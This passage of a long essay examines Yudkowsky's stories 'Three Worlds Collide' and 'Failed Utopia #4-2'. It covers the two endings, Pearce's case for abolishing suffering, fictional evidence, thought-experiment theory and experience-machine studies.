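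These differences matter for the theory as well as for the ranking. Yudkowsky can say that humans disagree about what is good, and that some of them are mistaken, only if they share one standard underneath their opinions. A reader named Anna asked whether Hollerith would change his mind if he knew more and thought faster. Yudkowsky gave a 95% chance that he would under a substantial fraction of the reasonable interpretations of that phrase, and about an 80% chance that he would under most of them. Hollerith replied that it was absurd to make up such numbers. If Yudkowsky was wrong about him, then on Yudkowsky's theory Hollerith was not mistaken about morality but was asking a different question, as the Babyeaters were.

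We can learn less from the novella about minds with a different origin. Nearly everything recognisable in the Babyeaters comes from life in tribes, where individuals had to cooperate, remember who had cheated and care what others thought of them. Carl complained that such an improbable species was a poor warning about the loss of human values, and that Yudkowsky should have extrapolated from something common among animals on Earth. But a more plausible animal would still have ancestors and companions. A paperclip maximiser could have had neither, so it might lack honour and friendship as completely as it lacks mercy.

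After argument fails, the crew can either use force or tolerate what the Babyeaters do. The Pilot wants to destroy the alien ship, raise an army and rescue the children. The Master of Fandom, the ship's expert on stories, asks what will happen when the rescued children grow up. Akon refuses to fire because the Babyeaters have not fired, even after learning that humans do not eat their young. He thinks of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both betray than if both cooperate. The Confessor stops the quarrel by demanding to know what the Pilot would put in place of the world he wants to end. A third ship arrives at the nova before anyone answers.

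## The Super Happy People and the two endings

The third ship looks like a blob covered in tentacles, and its first message is in English. The crew's software worked out the language from the library the Babyeaters had sent them, which included everything the humans had sent the Babyeaters. The crew write that they love the humans and want them to be super happy, and they ask whether the humans would like to have sex.

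The human officers see that this is a sensible greeting. Humans store inherited information in DNA and think with neurons, but the newcomers use one system for both, so they exchange thoughts whenever they exchange genetic material. Sex was probably their ancestors' only way of talking, and it became their idea of love. When Akon, the human commander, confirms that human genes and brains are separate, the alien he is speaking to weeps, because it has crossed space looking for other minds and believes that none of them can love.

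### Why human pain horrifies them

The newcomers call themselves the Maximum Fun-Fun Ultra Super Happy People. Once they had the technology, they removed bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict. They have no crime or war and devote themselves to intense pleasure, above all sex and childbirth. They never say anything they do not believe, so they have no jokes, modesty or fiction. Their spokeswoman, the Lady 3rd Kiritsugu, observes that humans also prefer pleasure to pain, truth to lies and peace to violence. She cannot tell whether humanity kept its suffering by mistake or because it wants something different.

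She is in command because the Super Happy People feel what others feel, and most of her crew collapsed after learning about the Babyeater children. The kiritsugu, a small group, trace their way of thinking to ancestors who gave up happiness and suppressed their emotions to help others more skilfully. Akon is a little ashamed that his own officers learned the same facts and kept working through their tears.

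Akon tries to find common ground in this sympathy. If the Super Happy People hurt when others hurt, he argues, they must also think that pain is sometimes better than pleasure. The Lady 3rd replies that they have a general capacity to share feelings and never thought to exclude pain, because they did not expect to meet a starfaring species that still suffered. If they met a species they could not repair, they would edit the capacity to exclude pain and give themselves an urge to relieve suffering instead. Akon thinks sympathetic pain is part of being a good person, but she regards it as a side effect of the general capacity to share feelings.

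Akon then says that humans chose to keep pain. Choice, she answers, "matters less to our values than to yours", and human children never chose to keep pain. She says a child with a broken finger has no theory about the meaning of pain and only wants it to stop. The Super Happy People, she says, will answer any child who calls for it to stop, even if that takes 65,536 ships.

The humans had used nearly the same argument about the Babyeaters, whose children run from their parents and do not yet share the adult belief in sacrifice. A broken finger is far less terrible, though, than spending a month dying in a parent's stomach. Human children also usually live long enough to judge whether their childhood was worth its pains, while ninety-nine in a hundred Babyeater children die before they can. But the Lady 3rd can grant both differences and still ask why a painless childhood would be worse.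 Akon cannot explain why doctors only partly numb a crying ten-year-old's hand.

### The settlement

The Super Happy People propose to combine the values of all three species and to compensate each for the changes the others demand.

| Species | Must give up | Must take on | Gets in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eating conscious children; bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Children who become self-aware only after the hunt | Two other species that also eat their infants |
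| Humans | Bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Having many more infants and eating most of them just before they become conscious | The aliens' form of love, and neighbours who make art and jokes that humans enjoy |
| Super Happy People | Their preference for simple pleasures | The same eating of infants; a sense of humour; more complex pleasures, if the total hardly falls | Neighbours who do not suffer, and sex with humans through mechanical aids |

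The young Babyeaters could still flee, scream and make simple objections, but they would not be conscious and so would feel no fear. The Lady 3rd expects the Babyeaters to refuse this change and intends to impose it by force.

Akon finds the proposal "unbelievably civilized". His own crew's best plan was to alter the Babyeater children's minds, sterilise the adults, and imprison or kill those who resisted. None of the humans had thought about compensation. He suspects that the Super Happy People would have made the same offer if they had been the weaker side.

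Several readers thought the terms were much less fair. One argued that the bargain cannot be symmetrical, because the Babyeaters would never have proposed it if they had been in the stronger position. Another wrote that alien art and jokes are worth almost nothing to people who have to surrender their identity for them. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the Super Happy People believe they offered cooperation and the Babyeaters rejected it. He added that they are not attached, as humans are, to their present personality or to individual choice. They therefore believe they are making a fair sacrifice, although changing themselves is a much smaller loss for them than for a human.

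Humanity cannot resist the Super Happy People by force. The officers estimate that the aliens think fifteen to thirty times as fast as humans, and the alien ship is growing by 2% an hour, fast enough to split in two every thirty-five hours.

The Ship's Engineer then reports that the Babyeaters' value for a constant in the physics of interstellar travel is ten billion times the human one, and that a test with the ship's drive has shown the Babyeaters are right. Human physicists had evidently falsified the number to hide that any ship with a medium-sized drive can make a star explode. Destroying a star also destroys its starlines, so if the crew blows up the star where the three ships have met, the Super Happy People will never reach humanity.

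They will never reach the Babyeaters either, and the children will go on dying. The officers had been ready to die for this plan, but they cannot bring themselves to sacrifice the children. Akon accepts the settlement. The Lady 3rd asks whether he is allied with the Babyeater ship, he says no without thinking, and she destroys it at once. As the human ship prepares to go home, the Lord Pilot lunges and the Ship's Confessor draws the stunner that only he may use.

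### How readers decided which ending was true

Part five ends there, with the Confessor's arm in motion. Yudkowsky offered two continuations. In one, the Confessor stuns the Pilot. Yudkowsky kept the other hidden and said it would become the true ending only if a reader suggested it before he posted the next part the following day. He borrowed the device from visual novels, interactive fiction that often has a "normal" ending and a "true" one.

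He had already written both versions, so readers could only change which one counted. He wrote the acceptance ending first, and the alternative only after he noticed another way out. He told a reader that he had considered blowing up the Earth's sun before he thought of blowing up a colony's.

Readers proposed many escapes. Some wanted to threaten the Super Happy People with human suffering, the one thing they could not bear. Others wanted to rig inhabited systems to explode if an alien ship appeared. One suggested destroying humanity's central hub so that some of the scattered branches might survive. Several wanted the Confessor to stun Akon, and several correctly proposed destroying the star Huygens, whose colony lay between the meeting place and Earth. Both happen in the ending that Yudkowsky then published as the true one.

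### Two prices

In the Normal Ending, humanity keeps Akon's promise. The Super Happy People deal with the Babyeaters first, which gives humans a few weeks to prepare. A quarter of the ship's crew commit suicide when they learn the terms. Akon expects the proportion on Earth to be higher, and many parents kill their children as well as themselves. The government tries to prevent this, but it also hides the bodies from an alien ship overhead, because the Super Happy People would intervene if they knew.

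The Super Happy People have changed their sense of beauty, as they promised. The ships that come for everyone else, which used to be ugly, are now made of a shifting crystal that humans and Babyeaters would both admire. Akon pinches his arm hard to feel pain for the last time, and weeps. The last line is "And he lived happily ever after."

In the True Ending, the Confessor stuns Akon, who is sane but would keep his word. The Confessor then orders the ship back to Huygens, even though he has no right to lead. He belongs to the tiny minority of people born before star travel, and he has sworn not to take command. At Huygens, the crew uses a public prediction market to bet nearly everything it owns that the route to Earth will close in three hours and forty-one minutes, and that everyone still in the system will die within half an hour of that. The traders understand the warning immediately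 and run for the starports with their children.

The head of the colony's financial clearing house begs for nine hours, enough to evacuate the whole planet. In the time she has, she cannot save even a tenth of its children. When she threatens to destroy the ship, her own Confessor stuns her. The crew stays to die with the colony when the star explodes. The Engineer, whose home planet this is, says they have killed fifteen billion people.

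The route between the Super Happy People and the Babyeaters does not pass through Huygens, so the Babyeater children are rescued in both endings. The endings differ in whether humanity sacrifices a colony to keep its nature.

### The case for accepting

The simplest argument for accepting the aliens' changes is the number of people who die to prevent them. One reader would have declined the changes as a gift but could not see choosing fifteen billion deaths over them. Another asked what humanity would be giving up, since the infants eaten would never have been conscious, the disgust would disappear, and people would gain better medicine, new emotions and a strong ally if a less friendly species appeared. At least half a dozen readers of the True Ending said they would have taken the bargain or saw little wrong with it.

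Akon also reasons that any species that reaches the stars must have learned to cooperate, or it would already have blown up its own suns. Humanity survived by hiding from itself how to do this. He believes, thinking again of the Prisoner's Dilemma, that the Super Happy People have cooperated as fairly as they could and that humanity owes them the same.

A reader pointed out that the comparison may not fit, because in a true Prisoner's Dilemma both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Someone who would rather lose Huygens than change humanity considers the settlement the worse outcome, so the comparison helps only those who already find the bargain tolerable.

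### The case for destroying Huygens

The strongest reason to refuse is that the change alters what people want. Everyone will be glad of it afterwards, but that is no evidence that the change was right, and the same goes for Stephen's future contentment on Mars. The Lord Pilot calls the result inhuman. Akon, arguing for acceptance, says it would be "less than human" but not by very much, and that people would still have art, stories and love.

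Some readers worried about what would happen after this meeting, because the Super Happy People mean to compromise with every species they find. If each species counts equally, the share given to human values would fall from one third now to one twelfth after nine more encounters. One reader was far from sure that this compromise would be very bad, but thought that a general policy of compromise would dilute everyone's values into oblivion.

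The suicides also make the Normal Ending less peaceful than it looks. Yudkowsky never gives the total human population, but if it were above sixty billion and a quarter of all humans killed themselves, as a quarter of the crew did, more than fifteen billion people would die. The officers did not have this figure when they decided, but one reader made a similar comparison in defence of the True Ending.

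The refusal to wait is harder to defend. Suppose that a trillion people live beyond Huygens and that changing a person is as bad as killing her. Five more hours would then be worth the risk only if the aliens had less than a 1.5% chance of arriving in that time, since fifteen billion is 1.5% of a trillion. If changing a person is only a tenth as bad as killing her, the limit rises to 15%. In the Normal Ending an alien ship follows the humans home almost at once, so the danger is real. But the President fairly objects that nobody knows how close behind the aliens are.

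Even if all these arguments hold, there is an objection on the Babyeaters' behalf. The crew kills billions to save humanity from forced alteration, but leaves open the route the Super Happy People will use to forcibly alter the Babyeaters. A reader of the later rerun complained that the characters never question this. The characters could answer that eating conscious children justifies force and human sorrow does not, but the Super Happy People think both do.

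Yudkowsky presents the Confessor as a flawed hero. In the epilogue, as the crew waits for the blast, the Confessor admits that he raped and murdered a girl when he was seventeen, and says he hopes he has now made up for it. He also remarks that people who are sure they are right can kill any number of strangers by pressing a button, whether or not they are right.

### Are the Super Happy People wireheads?

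The usual objection to a life of pure pleasure is that it leaves everything else out. The Confessor relies on it when he asks Akon whether he would like a life free of sorrow, "having sex all day long", and Akon says he would not really. An unsigned essay, All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, argues that the plot undermines this objection. People reject wireheading because they want friends, achievements and discoveries, and the Super Happy People have all of these. They came to see the exploding star out of curiosity, they were delighted to meet strangers, and their science is ahead of everyone else's.

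The philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. All The Tropes replaces the fool with a satisfied Archimedes, which makes the dissatisfied life much harder to defend. The essay gives this as the reason so many readers thought the Normal Ending was better than the True Ending.

The criticism is right about wireheading. It also means that these aliens are not in Nozick's experience machine, since their friends and discoveries are real. But the officers also object on grounds of consent and because of the particular things humans would lose. The Super Happy People's interests are also not quite as rich as Archimedes's. They have no fiction or jokes, and they offer to learn to want more complex pleasures, which suggests that their present ones are fairly simple. Yudkowsky told readers that he had made them as nice as an alien species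 could be while remaining irrevocably opposed to human values. He noticed that their arguments were persuading some readers, and wondered how that would turn out in real life.

### Pearce's case for abolishing suffering

David Pearce had defended a programme like the Super Happy People's since *The Hedonistic Imperative*, which he put online in 1995. He argues that suffering exists because it helped our ancestors pass on their genes, and that this is no reason to keep it once biotechnology can replace it. He would also end the suffering of other animals, including the prey of wild predators. When one of Yudkowsky's readers dismissed concern for the Babyeater children by remarking that nobody wants to make lions eat vegetables, another replied that they did want to.

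The obvious difficulty is that pain is useful. People born without the ability to feel it often injure themselves badly without noticing. Pearce answers that the warning depends on the difference between better and worse states, and both can be pleasant. Suppose a person's feelings now range from −10 to +10, and engineers raise the range to between +70 and +100. A hot stove might take her from 95 to 72. She would still pull her hand away, and she would still prefer some books and friends to others. Pearce calls these differences gradients of bliss. They distinguish his proposal from wireheading, in which nothing a person does affects how she feels.

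One reply is that some suffering is a fitting response to the world. A widow with Pearce's engineering might remember her husband, miss his company, and feel very happy instead of ecstatic. Many people would think something was missing from her love. Pearce can answer that they are judging her by present-day humans, whose cheerfulness at a funeral usually means indifference. This explains part of the reaction, but probably not all of it, because people who know she loved him may still think his death ought to hurt. In the epilogue, the Lady Sensory suggests that the Engineer have himself stunned so that he won't suffer in his last minutes. He refuses, because "if hurting is that much of a crime, then the Superhappies are right."

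Struggle would be easier to keep than grief in a world without pain. A chess player can strain for hours without being in pain, and Yudkowsky had already suggested in *Serious Stories* that striving might be what matters in a story and that pain only accompanies it. Someone who wants to keep pain for the sake of struggle would also have to argue that effort must sometimes hurt, or that a defeat which still feels wonderful is not really a defeat.

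Even if Pearce is right about everything else, one can still demand consent, since the fact that a life is better does not give strangers the right to impose it. But consent does not clearly favour the present arrangement, because no child agrees to be born able to suffer. A reader of part five suggested an option that neither Akon nor the Lady 3rd considers, in which the Super Happy People switch pain off by default and let people switch it on when they are old enough to decide. This would answer the Lady 3rd's argument about children and leave adults free to live as Akon wants to. It would still change every childhood, and people who had never felt pain might seldom choose to switch it on.

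### Whose values the crew is saving

The humans who reject the aliens' changes have already changed a good deal. The Confessor tells Akon that his own generation nearly tried to overthrow the government when their descendants legalised rape. Akon finds this quaint. He thinks of the old law as a kind of Prohibition and cannot imagine what harm its repeal could do. The Confessor gives up trying to explain, but he still calls Akon's generation beautiful and says the future belongs to them.

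Some readers did not share his tolerance. One argued that a society that lets one person force pleasure on another cannot complain when the Super Happy People do it to everybody. Another sided with the aliens partly because the humans were no moral example. On Yudkowsky's theory of moral words, the story's humans could be mistaken about forced pleasure by the same standard we use. But a present-day reader who thinks they are mistaken has to admit that the crew dies for values that differ from her own on a serious question.

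One possible defense of the Confessor is that humanity reached its new customs over five hundred years, through its own arguments and votes, while the aliens would rewrite everyone in a few weeks. This difference explains why he might accept one change and resist the other, but it does not show that the slow change was an improvement. He once thought it was a disaster, and he now says he remembers too much to be trusted with the decision.

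### Sympathy, boredom and consciousness

Yudkowsky had suggested a way to judge such species in *In Praise of Boredom*, published less than two weeks before the novella began. He listed sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities most important for the future to keep, and added that if aliens had evolved just these few, "we might even want to be friends". He admitted that any attempt at such a short list was bound to fail.

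| Quality | Babyeaters | Super Happy People |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | They love their children and their friends, but consider mercy a crime | They share others' pain until they collapse, but would edit this out if they could not relieve it |
| Boredom | They write literature, do science and explore | They are curious and inventive, though their pleasures seem simple |
| Consciousness | Yes, including the children they eat | Yes, as far as the humans can tell |

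The Super Happy People have all three, though there is some doubt about boredom. Their sympathy is in one way greater than ours, but they regard its painful side as optional. The Babyeaters have boredom and consciousness, but their sympathy is warped. Both do far better than a paperclip maximiser, which might have none of the three. By the list's standard, a galaxy of Super Happy People would keep most of what makes a future worth having, so the Normal Ending is a poor example of a nearly worthless future.

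The essay said only that we *might* want such aliens as friends, and the novella gives reasons for that caution. Akon complains to the Confessor that all three species have empathy and a sense of fairness. He says this ought to have been enough, but it only lets them be "horrible by each others' standards". The Super Happy People, unlike a paperclip maximiser, care so much about how human children feel that they will not leave humanity alone. The Lord Pilot felt the same about the Babyeaters' children before he knew the Super Happy People existed.

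## What an invented story can and cannot prove

Readers who took sides over Stephen's new home, or over the colony at Huygens, were judging events that Yudkowsky had made up. He had already warned against treating fiction as evidence. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complains that more than half the time when he brings up advanced AI, the first reply mentions the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. According to LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he coined the name for this mistake in a 2003 talk.

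Yudkowsky starts his argument with an example from Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without a successor. That ending may be much more probable than human heroes winning a war against robot warriors, but it would make a dull film. The films people remember therefore reflect what audiences enjoy and are not a representative sample of what might happen.

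Correcting for audience tastes is not enough, because a storyteller must also commit to one course of events. A forecaster can assign probabilities to several outcomes and can say "I don't know". Yudkowsky parodies a novelist who tries this, whose hero creeps through an alien ship carrying a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. Real novelists must pick one, and each detail they add makes the whole plot less likely, though readers remember it by its title as if it were a single idea. If a plot needs ten independent details to come true and each has an even chance, all ten come true once in 1,024 cases.

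Yudkowsky uses bits to measure the work of singling out one future, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer that halves the possibilities. With 2¹⁰⁰ possible futures, 98 such answers leave four, and two more leave one. Someone who begins by asking whether AIs will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped nearly all of this work. Even if the answer is "no", the conversation has begun with robot armies and the question of who will win, and nobody asks what other kinds of mind people might build.

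Yudkowsky thought people treat a film somewhat like a historical case, as if its events had happened on some other planet. They don't literally believe it, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the day of the nuclear war in the Terminator series. He once caught himself doing this. Someone had cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in a Vernor Vinge novel, as a sign that connecting brains to computers would not make people much more intelligent. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that Tunç did not exist. The example showed only that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, which is some evidence of what Vinge expected, though he may have had other reasons.

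### Whether Yudkowsky's own stories break the rule

Yudkowsky offered neither story as a forecast. "Failed Utopia #4-2" departs from his expectations in the direction Bostrom described. He thought most programmers who made such mistakes would kill everyone, but a story in which everyone dies at once would leave no one like Stephen to object. Someone who generalised from the story would conclude that a badly designed AI tends to leave people young, safe and well fed, which is nearly the opposite of what he believed. "Three Worlds Collide" is even further from a forecast, because he admitted to Carl that he had thought of the aliens before working out how they evolved.

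An author can settle a disputed question inside a story by making a character right about it. The AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" never wants to lie and understands people completely, so when it predicts that both sexes will be considerably happier within about a week, readers tend to take this as a fact. Hanson did so when he asked what Stephen would think a year later. The prediction rests on Yudkowsky's opinion that the sexes are badly matched, and having a superintelligence repeat that opinion adds no evidence for it. One commenter noticed that readers are left either trusting the AI and rejecting a future that would make them happier, or trusting their own judgement and finding the superintelligence remarkably stupid.

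Readers made a similar complaint about a later piece, a dialogue involving robot aliens called Klurl and Trapaucius. Yudkowsky had introduced it as best considered nonfiction with a fictional frame, and a critic accused him of "cheating evidence into play". A defender answered that Klurl's examples are real, and the critic replied that Klurl himself is fictional. Both were partly right. A true example is evidence even when a fictional character gives it. But Klurl thinks of true examples because his author already knows which ones are true, so his success doesn't show that a real person could have picked them in advance.

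### Counterexamples, possibilities and probabilities

An invented story cannot show how often anything happens, but it can refute a principle that is meant to cover every possible situation. The principle that happiness is all that matters is one of these, so one imagined case can refute it, even a case that will never arise. Imagining a black swan does not refute "all swans are white", because that claim is only about the swans that exist.

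"Failed Utopia #4-2" can serve as a counterexample to the happiness principle only if readers compare the world the AI built with one in which it cured ageing but left Stephen at home with Helen. By the AI's account, the world it built is happier, so anyone who thinks it worse must give up the principle. Preferring the AI's world to the present, as many readers did, doesn't defend the principle, because that world is healthier and safer as well as happier.

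A story can also show that something is possible, but only in a weak sense. At best, a coherent plot shows that its events involve no contradiction, and readers can miss a contradiction, as they do in many time travel stories. The plot does not show that physics or biology would allow the events. Weak possibility is sometimes enough to refute a claim. If a programmer says that his list of precautions rules out every bad outcome, a single bad outcome that the list permits proves him wrong. "Failed Utopia #4-2" describes such an outcome for a list that covers lying and tampering with minds. However, Yudkowsky mentions only a handful of the 107 precautions, so readers have to take his word that the AI's plan complies with the rest.

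"Three Worlds Collide" mainly demonstrates that there could be intelligent, loyal and honest aliens whose nearest equivalent of "good" refers to something monstrous, as Yudkowsky's theory of moral words requires. He gave the Babyeaters an evolutionary history to make them believable, which is why Carl's objections to that history mattered. The history does not establish that argument could never change such aliens' minds. The crew never sends them a case against eating children. The Xenopsychologist only predicts that it would fail, and Yudkowsky could have written a Babyeater who changed its mind. Someone who thinks any sufficiently rational mind would see that eating children is wrong will regard the Babyeaters as impossible, like a competent mathematician who sincerely rejects every proof.

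The novella also supplies counterexamples to some principles about value. For example, the Babyeaters, however unlikely they are, challenge the view that empathy and a sense of fairness are enough to make a society good. The two endings resemble an experiment because they start from the same situation and differ in one decision, but they prove less than an experiment would because Yudkowsky also chose what followed from each decision. If nobody had committed suicide after the surrender, or if the aliens had needed a year to reach Huygens, readers would have compared very different losses.

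Neither story is evidence that anything in it is probable. To argue that engineers are likely to build an AI like the one Stephen meets, someone would have to examine how engineers build AIs.

### Norton, Gendler and Dennett on thought experiments

Even when a story is the right kind of evidence for a claim, a plain argument might do as well. Philosophers have debated this about thought experiments in general, often using Galileo's case against the view that heavier bodies fall faster. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. On that view, the light stone would hold the heavy one back, so the pair would fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it would also fall faster. Both cannot be true, so the view must be wrong.

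The philosopher of science John Norton holds that thought experiments are arguments that assume an imaginary situation and include particulars that don't matter to the general conclusion. Anyone can write Galileo's contradiction as a series of steps without mentioning the stones. Norton concludes that a thought experiment is exactly as reliable as the argument it contains, because it has no other source of knowledge.

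The philosopher Tamar Gendler thinks that the argument loses something without the imagined stones. Faced with the bare argument, a stubborn follower of Aristotle could say, without contradicting himself, that two stones tied together are not really one body, or that they have no definite natural speed. But when he pictures the stones, he can see that a piece of string could hardly make such a difference, because he is drawing on a lifetime of handling objects that he never put into words. Gendler later gave a more everyday example. People asked whether four elephants would fit in a neighbour's living room answer by picturing the room.

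Norton's method turns "Failed Utopia #4-2" into an argument with three premises:

1. If happiness is all that matters, a world with more happiness is always better.
2. The AI's world has more happiness than one in which it healed people and left families together.
3. The AI's world is not better.

It follows that happiness is not all that matters. Stephen's missing wedding ring and the blue spark of the Earth add nothing to the logic. But a hedonist will deny the third premise, and the argument gives her no reason to accept it.

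Gendler's account explains why telling the story might still help. A reader who accepts the happiness principle in the abstract may find, when Stephen whispers Helen's name, that she thinks promises matter in themselves. But imagining the scene also stirs up her dislike of dungeons. Norton's definition sets aside irrelevant particulars, but in a moral case it may be hard to tell which particulars are irrelevant.

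Daniel Dennett suggested testing an invented story by varying its details to see whether the reader's judgement changes. If it changes with a detail that ought not to matter, that detail was producing some of the judgement. Dennett called this turning the knobs and credited the idea to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He had coined the phrase "intuition pump" for such stories in 1980, in a reply to John Searle, and he thought there were good ones as well as bad ones. Searle had imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook so well that his written answers pass for a native speaker's, and had concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Dennett objected that the picture of a man shuffling slips of paper led people to overlook how enormous the program would have to be.

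Some of Yudkowsky's readers already thought of the story this way. One comment reads, in full, "Awesome intuition pump." Another reader thought the story depended on the feeling that a much better future, which Yudkowsky never describes, had been within reach. This reader suspected that being in a same-sex relationship was why the story left them cold, but did not doubt that someone could write a similar story that would horrify them.

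### Turning the knobs on "Failed Utopia #4-2"

A commenter on "Failed Utopia #4-2" told Yudkowsky that he was cheating by having Stephen kidnapped, because getting trapped "would make almost anything a dystopia". The commenter proposed a version in which a slightly friendlier AI introduces the verthandi, and counterparts for women, into an otherwise unchanged Earth. The commenter thought this would only double the number of genders, and that everyone would gain. The charge of cheating is largely fair, since a stone cell and decades without transport would spoil almost any paradise. In the commenter's version, Stephen wakes up beside Helen, and either of them might eventually leave for a more suitable partner. Enough such departures would produce the drifting apart that Yudkowsky had found sad. That is a reason for regret, but regret is much milder than what Stephen feels on Mars.

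The villain's appearance should not affect how a reader judges the arrangements it describes. Yudkowsky makes it a shrivelled thing that might as well have worn a sign saying "VILLAIN", and it calls itself evil. If a reader would mind the same arrangements less when a kindly doctor explained them to Stephen in a sunny garden, part of her first reaction was to the staging.

Two other choices affect the mood and are more than staging. The plot ends minutes after Stephen learns the truth. One commenter recalled advice that writers should imagine living in a future for some time, since a world that sounds wonderful on arrival may prove unsatisfying, and thought this story showed the same effect in reverse. Yudkowsky also made Stephen a happily married man. A lonely man dying of cancer would have woken in the same cell with much less to lose. Stephen's loss is real and a reader can reasonably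 pity him, but she has seen only one bad morning in one life out of billions.

The story could also be changed so that Stephen keeps his daughter, parents and friends and loses only Helen. This answers the commenters who would have missed a father or a circle of friends, but the AI has still broken up a marriage against the wishes of both people in it. A commenter called Jiro isolated this objection with a version in which the AI creates nobody and does not separate the sexes. Instead, it gives everyone a more compatible partner from among living people and keeps the old partners on different planets. Everyone is happier. A reader who objects to this version cannot be objecting to artificial partners. Jiro then added a harsher version, in which the AI breaks up every couple and wireheads everyone because the pleasure outweighs the loss.

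Another commenter argued that if Stephen and Helen love each other, they should accept the separation, since each should be glad that the other will be happier. This follows if love is only a wish for the other person's happiness. But Stephen may also want to make Helen happy himself, and may think he should keep his promises to her even if she would be better off without him.

Finally, suppose the AI writes to everyone, describes its offer accurately, and moves only those who accept. Stephen declines and stays on Earth. If Helen accepts, he loses her as people already lose husbands and wives. Most of the outrage disappears, but a doubt remains about the verthandi, who cannot agree in advance to being made for somebody. One reader said that knowing a woman had been designed for him would ruin the relationship. Another replied that the designer could make the match equally good for her. That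 would make the relationship fairer, though it would still begin with somebody having a person created.

Consent matters more than the other three details. If the AI asks permission, there is no kidnapping, and people leave their relatives only by choice. But most people would still think an AI did wrong if it dissolved marriages without asking, even if it looked kind, moved nobody and spared every friendship. When details overlap like this, changing one at a time can mislead, because a detail can matter even when changing it alone has no effect, just as opening one of two locked doors does not free a prisoner.

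This result supports the case against the happiness principle, since consent and loyalty are things other than happiness. It gives less support to the claim that value is fragile, because the AI's use of force is an objection to how its world began. People born there later would never have lost a spouse as Helen's husband did, so anyone who thinks the world they live in is nearly worthless needs a reason that applies to their lives too.

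A hedonist can still try to explain the judgement away. People who overrule us for our own good are often wrong, so we learn to distrust them. She might say that readers still distrust the AI out of habit, even though Yudkowsky stipulates that it is right about happiness. This is a claim about what causes people's judgements, and researchers have tested similar claims about the experience machine, the most famous thought experiment against hedonism.

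### Nozick's experience machine, reversed

Nozick's experience machine gives people whatever experiences they like and makes them forget that they plugged in. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he offered two years at a time, and in *The Examined Life* (1989) he offered the rest of a person's life. He added that others can use the machines too, so nobody has to stay outside to help them. Most people still refuse. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Dan Weijers listed 28 scholars who wrote that the case refutes hedonism about well-being or similar theories.

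The refusals alone do not refute hedonism, because most people could care about something that has no value in itself, as many do about money. The more convincing version of the argument is that the value of contact with reality best explains why people refuse. A better explanation would undermine this argument.

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy, looked for one by reversing the case. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, explains that because of a mix-up your life so far has been a program in an experience machine, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard put this to undergraduates who had never studied philosophy. In the scenario, some were told nothing about their real lives, some that they were really in a maximum security prison in West Virginia, and some that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

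If people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine because they value reality, then most people who learn they are already inside it should ask to leave, at least when they would have a good life outside.

| Situation | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 offer, tested by Weijers | 84% |
| A shorter version, tested by Hindriks and Douven | 71% |
| Already in the machine, real life unknown | 54% |
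| Already in the machine, really a rich artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Already in the machine, really in prison | 13% |

De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call an irrational preference for the present state of affairs status quo bias. In the Monaco scenario, half the students said they would give up both reality and a fortune to stay where they were. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard defends the same view and adds that people may also be avoiding risk and that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning there.

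De Brigard questioned only 72 students. If he divided them equally among the three scenarios, there would be 24 in each, and the gap between 54% and 50% would be one student. The figures for Nozick's original offer also come from other studies, with different participants and wording.

In a more careful test, Weijers asked about a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine, so that neither option was simply the familiar one, and 55% chose the machine for her. The share choosing reality was about 40 percentage points lower than in Nozick's version. Weijers changed the scenario in stages. Removing irrelevant details lowered the share choosing reality by 16 points, asking people to choose for a stranger instead of themselves lowered it by another 12, and balancing the time inside and outside the machine lowered it by the last 12. So attachment to the familiar explains part of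 Nozick's result, but perhaps less than half of this drop.

Some people also refused Nozick's offer for reasons he had told them to ignore, such as a worry that the machine might break. Weijers found such reasons in 34% of those who refused. Guido Löhr found them in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the other people who did. One philosopher said they could not ignore their husband and son. If some trained philosophers cannot fully accept that the machine works, ordinary readers of "Failed Utopia #4-2" may not fully accept that Stephen will be happy in a week.

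To remove the bias against leaving one's current life, the philosophers Roger Crisp and Eden Lin compare two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside, one real and the other in a machine. They think the real life still seems better to most people, which hedonism cannot explain because both lives contain the same pleasure. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer object that this judgement is biased too. The person in the real life does some good for others, so we may be admiring her instead of asking which life is better for the person who lives it.

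De Brigard's critics doubt that the students preferred the familiar for its own sake. Basil Smith pointed out that leaving the machine would also mean losing every relationship they had. His experiments suggest that this loss made their bias look stronger than it was, though Weijers thinks some bias remains.

One can reverse Stephen's story in the same way. Suppose he has lived contentedly on Mars for thirty years with a verthandi he loves. A stranger tells him that an AI once took him from a wife called Helen and erased his memory of her. The stranger offers to send him back to Earth. Many readers would expect him to stay. If they side with the verthandi here, their objection to the original story is not that human marriages are better than the kind the AI designed.

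This doesn't show that their first judgement was a bias. A mother who refuses to exchange her daughter for a happier child would refuse just as firmly to give up the other child if she had raised that one instead. An outsider who saw only the two refusals might call her inconsistent, but in each case she is loyal to the child she knows.

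## How the stories persuaded their readers

A story can change readers' minds without giving them a good reason to, so whether Yudkowsky's fiction persuaded people is a separate question from what an invented case can prove. The evidence on persuasion consists of what readers wrote, a few things they did, and experiments with stories by other writers.

"Failed Utopia #4-2" drew about eight times as many comments as Yudkowsky's nonfiction post *31 Laws of Fun*, which appeared five days later and drew 36.

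### Empathy and twenty dollars
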